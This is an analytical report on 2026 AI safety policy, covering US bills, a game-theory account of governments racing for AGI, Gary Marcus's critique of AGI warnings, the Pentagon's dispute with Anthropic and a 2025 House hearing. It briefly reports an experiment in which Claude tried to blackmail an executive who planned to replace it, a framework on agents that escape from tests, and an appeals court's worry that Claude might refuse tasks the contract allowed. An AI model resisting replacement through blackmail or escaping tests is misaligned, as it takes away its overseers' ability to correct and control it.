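| Measure | Date in 2026 | Stage reached by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Order on assessing advanced models before release | June | Signed by the president |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Bill |
| California rules for AI auditors | 9 September | Law |
| Ban on superintelligence | September | Bill |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary promise |
| Local and state limits on data centres | 3 November | Passed by voters |
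| Paris Call | 9 November | Voluntary promise |
| UN framework on AI risks | 23 November | Appeal |

Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models in 2026, though more proposals arrived in October. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that would require independent audits before release and deal specifically with agents that escape from tests. Three other Democrats introduced a bill on AI risks, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported. Anthropic circulated a draft law that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, but only if a judge agreed. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes one policy specialist who found the draft reasonable but weaker than a rival bill already before the House.

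The Senate made more progress on data centres, which voters can see from the road and which were also the subject of the ballot measures. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will try to pass AI legislation, perhaps with help from sceptical Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have not decided whether to create a select committee, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Trump can veto any bill they pass. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate,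 the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

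## Whether warnings make governments race for AGI

Most measures that governments and legislators proposed in 2026 would restrain AI, but a government can also respond to a warning by trying to get the technology first. A minister who hears "This could be the most powerful technology ever built" could conclude both that AI is dangerous and that it would be very valuable to whoever controls it. Her response depends partly on what she expects rival countries to do.

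Suppose, using invented figures, that two rival governments each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 20 and the other loses 20. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so these gains and losses cancel out on average. Each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, which has a 3% chance of happening if one races and a 4% chance if both do.

| One government's expected result | Rival holds back | Rival races |
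|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −50 |
| It races | −10 | −40 |

Both governments do best if both hold back. But a government that expects its rival to race should race too, because if it holds back, it will still face most of the danger and will also lose the race.

A warning that doubles both the prize and the chance of catastrophe doubles every number in the table, so it doesn't change which choice is better. The better choice does change if a president believes only one part of the warning. He should race whatever his rival does if he believes in the prize but not the danger, and always hold back if he believes only in the danger.

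### Treating AI as a matter of national survival

Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders treat an issue as a matter of national survival that justifies exceptional measures. In the standard account, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, someone has to say what is under threat and an audience has to accept the claim. Coxon and Hubinger say that humanity is under threat, which is a reason to limit every developer. But a government's main job is to protect its own country, so its ministers can agree that the matter is urgent and decide that the real threat is a foreign rival with better AI.

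Developers can gain a lot from a government race for AGI. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI may buy more of it, help supply the electricity and drop rules that slow developers down. But it is also less likely to leave developers in control of the technology. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on export-control law because the country had no law specifically on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

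### Marcus's argument

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. By announcing that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity, which was more useful because they seemed independent. In his account, the companies grew rich, and the White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival. The government then tried to seize the technology and began using it in war, where the models' mistakes could accidentally escalate a conflict and perhaps kill millions of people.

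Marcus builds on an essay by Casey Mock, who says that people warning about AGI expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and failed to allow for impulsive people such as Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Marcus still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long to prepare.

The claim about publicity is plausible, but, as with Anthropic's share sale, nobody knows how the companies would have done without the warnings.

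His argument also depends on the technology being oversold. In the summer of 2025 he dismissed forecasts of AGI within two or three years, partly because language models still made illegal chess moves. A year later, AI agents had broken into real companies and Mythos was finding flaws in widely used software. A defence ministry would want such tools even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

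Marcus's main example is a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut ties with Anthropic, and its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, was at risk. Marcus says OpenAI then signed a weaker contract full of loopholes.

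He suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", and says that governments have taken the technology "by force". But the Pentagon banned Claude rather than seizing it. Officials who thought Claude was vital to national survival would hardly have forbidden their contractors to use it. They could do without Claude because OpenAI sold something similar, so the dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted a language model without the supplier's restrictions.

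Two courts have considered why the government acted. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. An internal Pentagon memorandum had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. On 25 September an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but said the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what a company does, not on its motives.

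Officials can resent criticism, or distrust a supplier that can limit what they do, without believing that AGI is near. Hype may have made them less willing to compromise, since a supplier's veto matters more when the tool seems more important, but neither court's explanation depends on hype.

### The House hearing of June 2025

There is better evidence from Congress on whether warnings persuaded Washington that it had to win the race. On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition from China, questioned three witnesses about AI at a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (transcript, 2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI to the space race and saying that the country was in a new Cold War.

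Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight an army of rogue machines. He then said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that the United States could not let this happen. But he said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act.

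One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said the United States was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China for economic and military advantage. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of it. He wanted the country to win the first, and for the second he recommended government tests for loss of control and a narrow dialogue with China.

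Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, quickly treated the warning as a reason to race. He told Beall that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", concluded "We have got to win", and asked about the location of data centres. Later he asked whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, answered "Absolutely". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

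Other members drew different conclusions. Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI and leave the whole world to deal with it. Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that could do its own research, but also said "We have to win this race". Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so a legislator who wants to win the race doesn't necessarily oppose restraint.

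#### What Anthropic asked for

Jack Clark of Anthropic told the committee that "America can win the race to build powerful AI" and that it must also get safety right. He expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it, and added, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

He asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China, more government testing and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. He also said the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. By Torres's figures, the whole country added roughly that much in 2024. Much of this would help Anthropic's business, and the prospect of imminent powerful AI made all of it sound urgent. Eight months later, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

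But Clark didn't use the race to argue for fewer rules. Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and Darin LaHood asked whether it would help the United States win. Beall said thousands of state bills would slow the companies down, though he also wanted federal guardrails. Clark preferred a federal law too, but thought the states should stay free to act until Congress passed one, because so little time remained.

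The committee exists to counter China, so its members would have talked about winning no matter what the witnesses said. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written the same week, describes the focus on beating China as unsurprising and presents how seriously members took safety as more striking. The warnings may have mainly added loss of control to a debate that was already about China.

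### AGI-minded members who speak only of China

The informal survey of Congress described earlier, *What Washington Says About AGI*, names 21 members who took AGI seriously in public. For seven of them, the main or only concern was losing a race to China:

| Concern about AGI | Republicans | Democrats and Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Only the race with China | 5 | 0 |
| Mostly the race with China | 1 | 1 |
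| Other dangers, alone or as well | 4 | 10 |

Nancy Mace, one of the five Republicans, said that if the United States fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Party seems to matter a lot to how members interpret AGI, although 21 people is a small group and the classification is rough.

The survey also found that most members with a recorded view on AI brought up China, including many who showed no sign of taking AGI seriously, so politicians evidently can want to beat China at AI without believing in AGI. Each member's scores are public, so someone could check whether members who take AGI more seriously also talk more about the race than others in their party, but it would still be hard to tell which belief came first.

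### The responses of September 2026

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown, and Trump rejected it the next day. He told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also said "We can put guardrails", but gave no details.

On 14 September he called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take over the world, The Straits Times reported. The same day he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He corresponds to the president in the invented example who believes in the prize but not the danger.

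The essay can't have made Trump want to race, because he had already ordered his officials to plan for American dominance in AI soon after taking office in January 2025. Marcus could reply that "whoever wins AI, wins" is itself a claim about an enormously powerful technology, and that Trump may have picked up the idea from years of such claims. But no evidence shows where he got it.

Members of Congress responded differently to the same warning. House Speaker Mike Johnson feared that rushed rules would give China an advantage, while California Democrat Ro Khanna called for a full pause on AI that improves itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

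China's response was less dismissive than the word "fearmongering" suggests. Amodei had also warned that the United States and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, and had asked for continued limits on chip sales to China. When a Reuters reporter asked for comment on both the slowdown and the supposed danger from China, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). The state-run Global Times complained that Amodei's essay was full of provisions to contain China and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

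The next day Guo himself called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China had just updated its official framework for AI safety. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had also published a warning that some countries could now find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chinese officials seem to have objected mainly to Amodei's warning about China, not to the idea that AI is dangerous.

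Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei wants the chip limits so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, but the limits look to a Chinese official like an attempt to win the race.

The two governments still cooperated a little. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes".

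In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He called the talks a dialogue on "SI", for superintelligence, but Trump uses that name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" means fake. The name therefore doesn't show that either government expects machines to surpass people.

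### Whether rivalry would have been enough

China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out and months before the pause letter. So the rivalry over AI began before the best-known warnings, although Altman was already warning about superhuman machines in 2015.

But a country can race for AI without racing for AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di describes the United States as chasing the moment when machines surpass people while fearing that China will get there first. He says China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. If he is right, Krishnamoorthi was wrong about an "all-out push", and talk of AGI may have given the United States a goal in the rivalry it would not otherwise have had. However, Chinese companies have narrowed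 the gap with the best American models, and the Chinese government may later decide to pursue AGI even if it wants only useful applications today.

In the invented example, a government that believes in both the prize and the danger should race only if it thinks its rival is racing. Its reason to race comes from being told that China will build the same thing regardless, not from being told that AI could kill everyone. Marcus's criticism therefore applies best to people such as Clark and Amodei, who give both messages, and much less to those who ask every country to stop.

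#### Atomic bombs and the computers of the 1980s

A warning helped to start the race for the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. At first the government only set up a committee and spent $6,000 on research. The huge programme began after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so technical evidence seems to have influenced the government more than the warning alone.

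A government can keep racing because it wrongly believes a rival is still competing. Torres told the House hearing that the United States and Nazi Germany had been "locked in a high-stakes race", but the German army had decided by 1942 that it could not build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this and kept going.

Fear of nuclear weapons later helped restrain them too, but slowly. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the first treaty limiting tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. Mahnken told the hearing that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because only a small group of people held a well-defined set of technologies. AI is harder to contain because anyone can copy an open-weight model.

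Governments can race to develop a technology without any talk of extinction, as they did with computing in the 1980s. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, hoping to build computers that could reason. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain started its own programme. Rivalry and the promise of a powerful technology were enough to start a race, although these programmes were tiny compared with today's spending on AI.

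We can't tell from history how much smaller the present race would be without the warnings, but researchers could test the warnings' effect on officials. They could show congressional staff the same description of AGI with a sentence about loss of control, a sentence about China, both or neither, then ask the staff how much they would spend on AGI and what limits on it they would accept. If the sentence about loss of control made staff want to spend more even without the sentence about China, that would be good evidence for Marcus's view.
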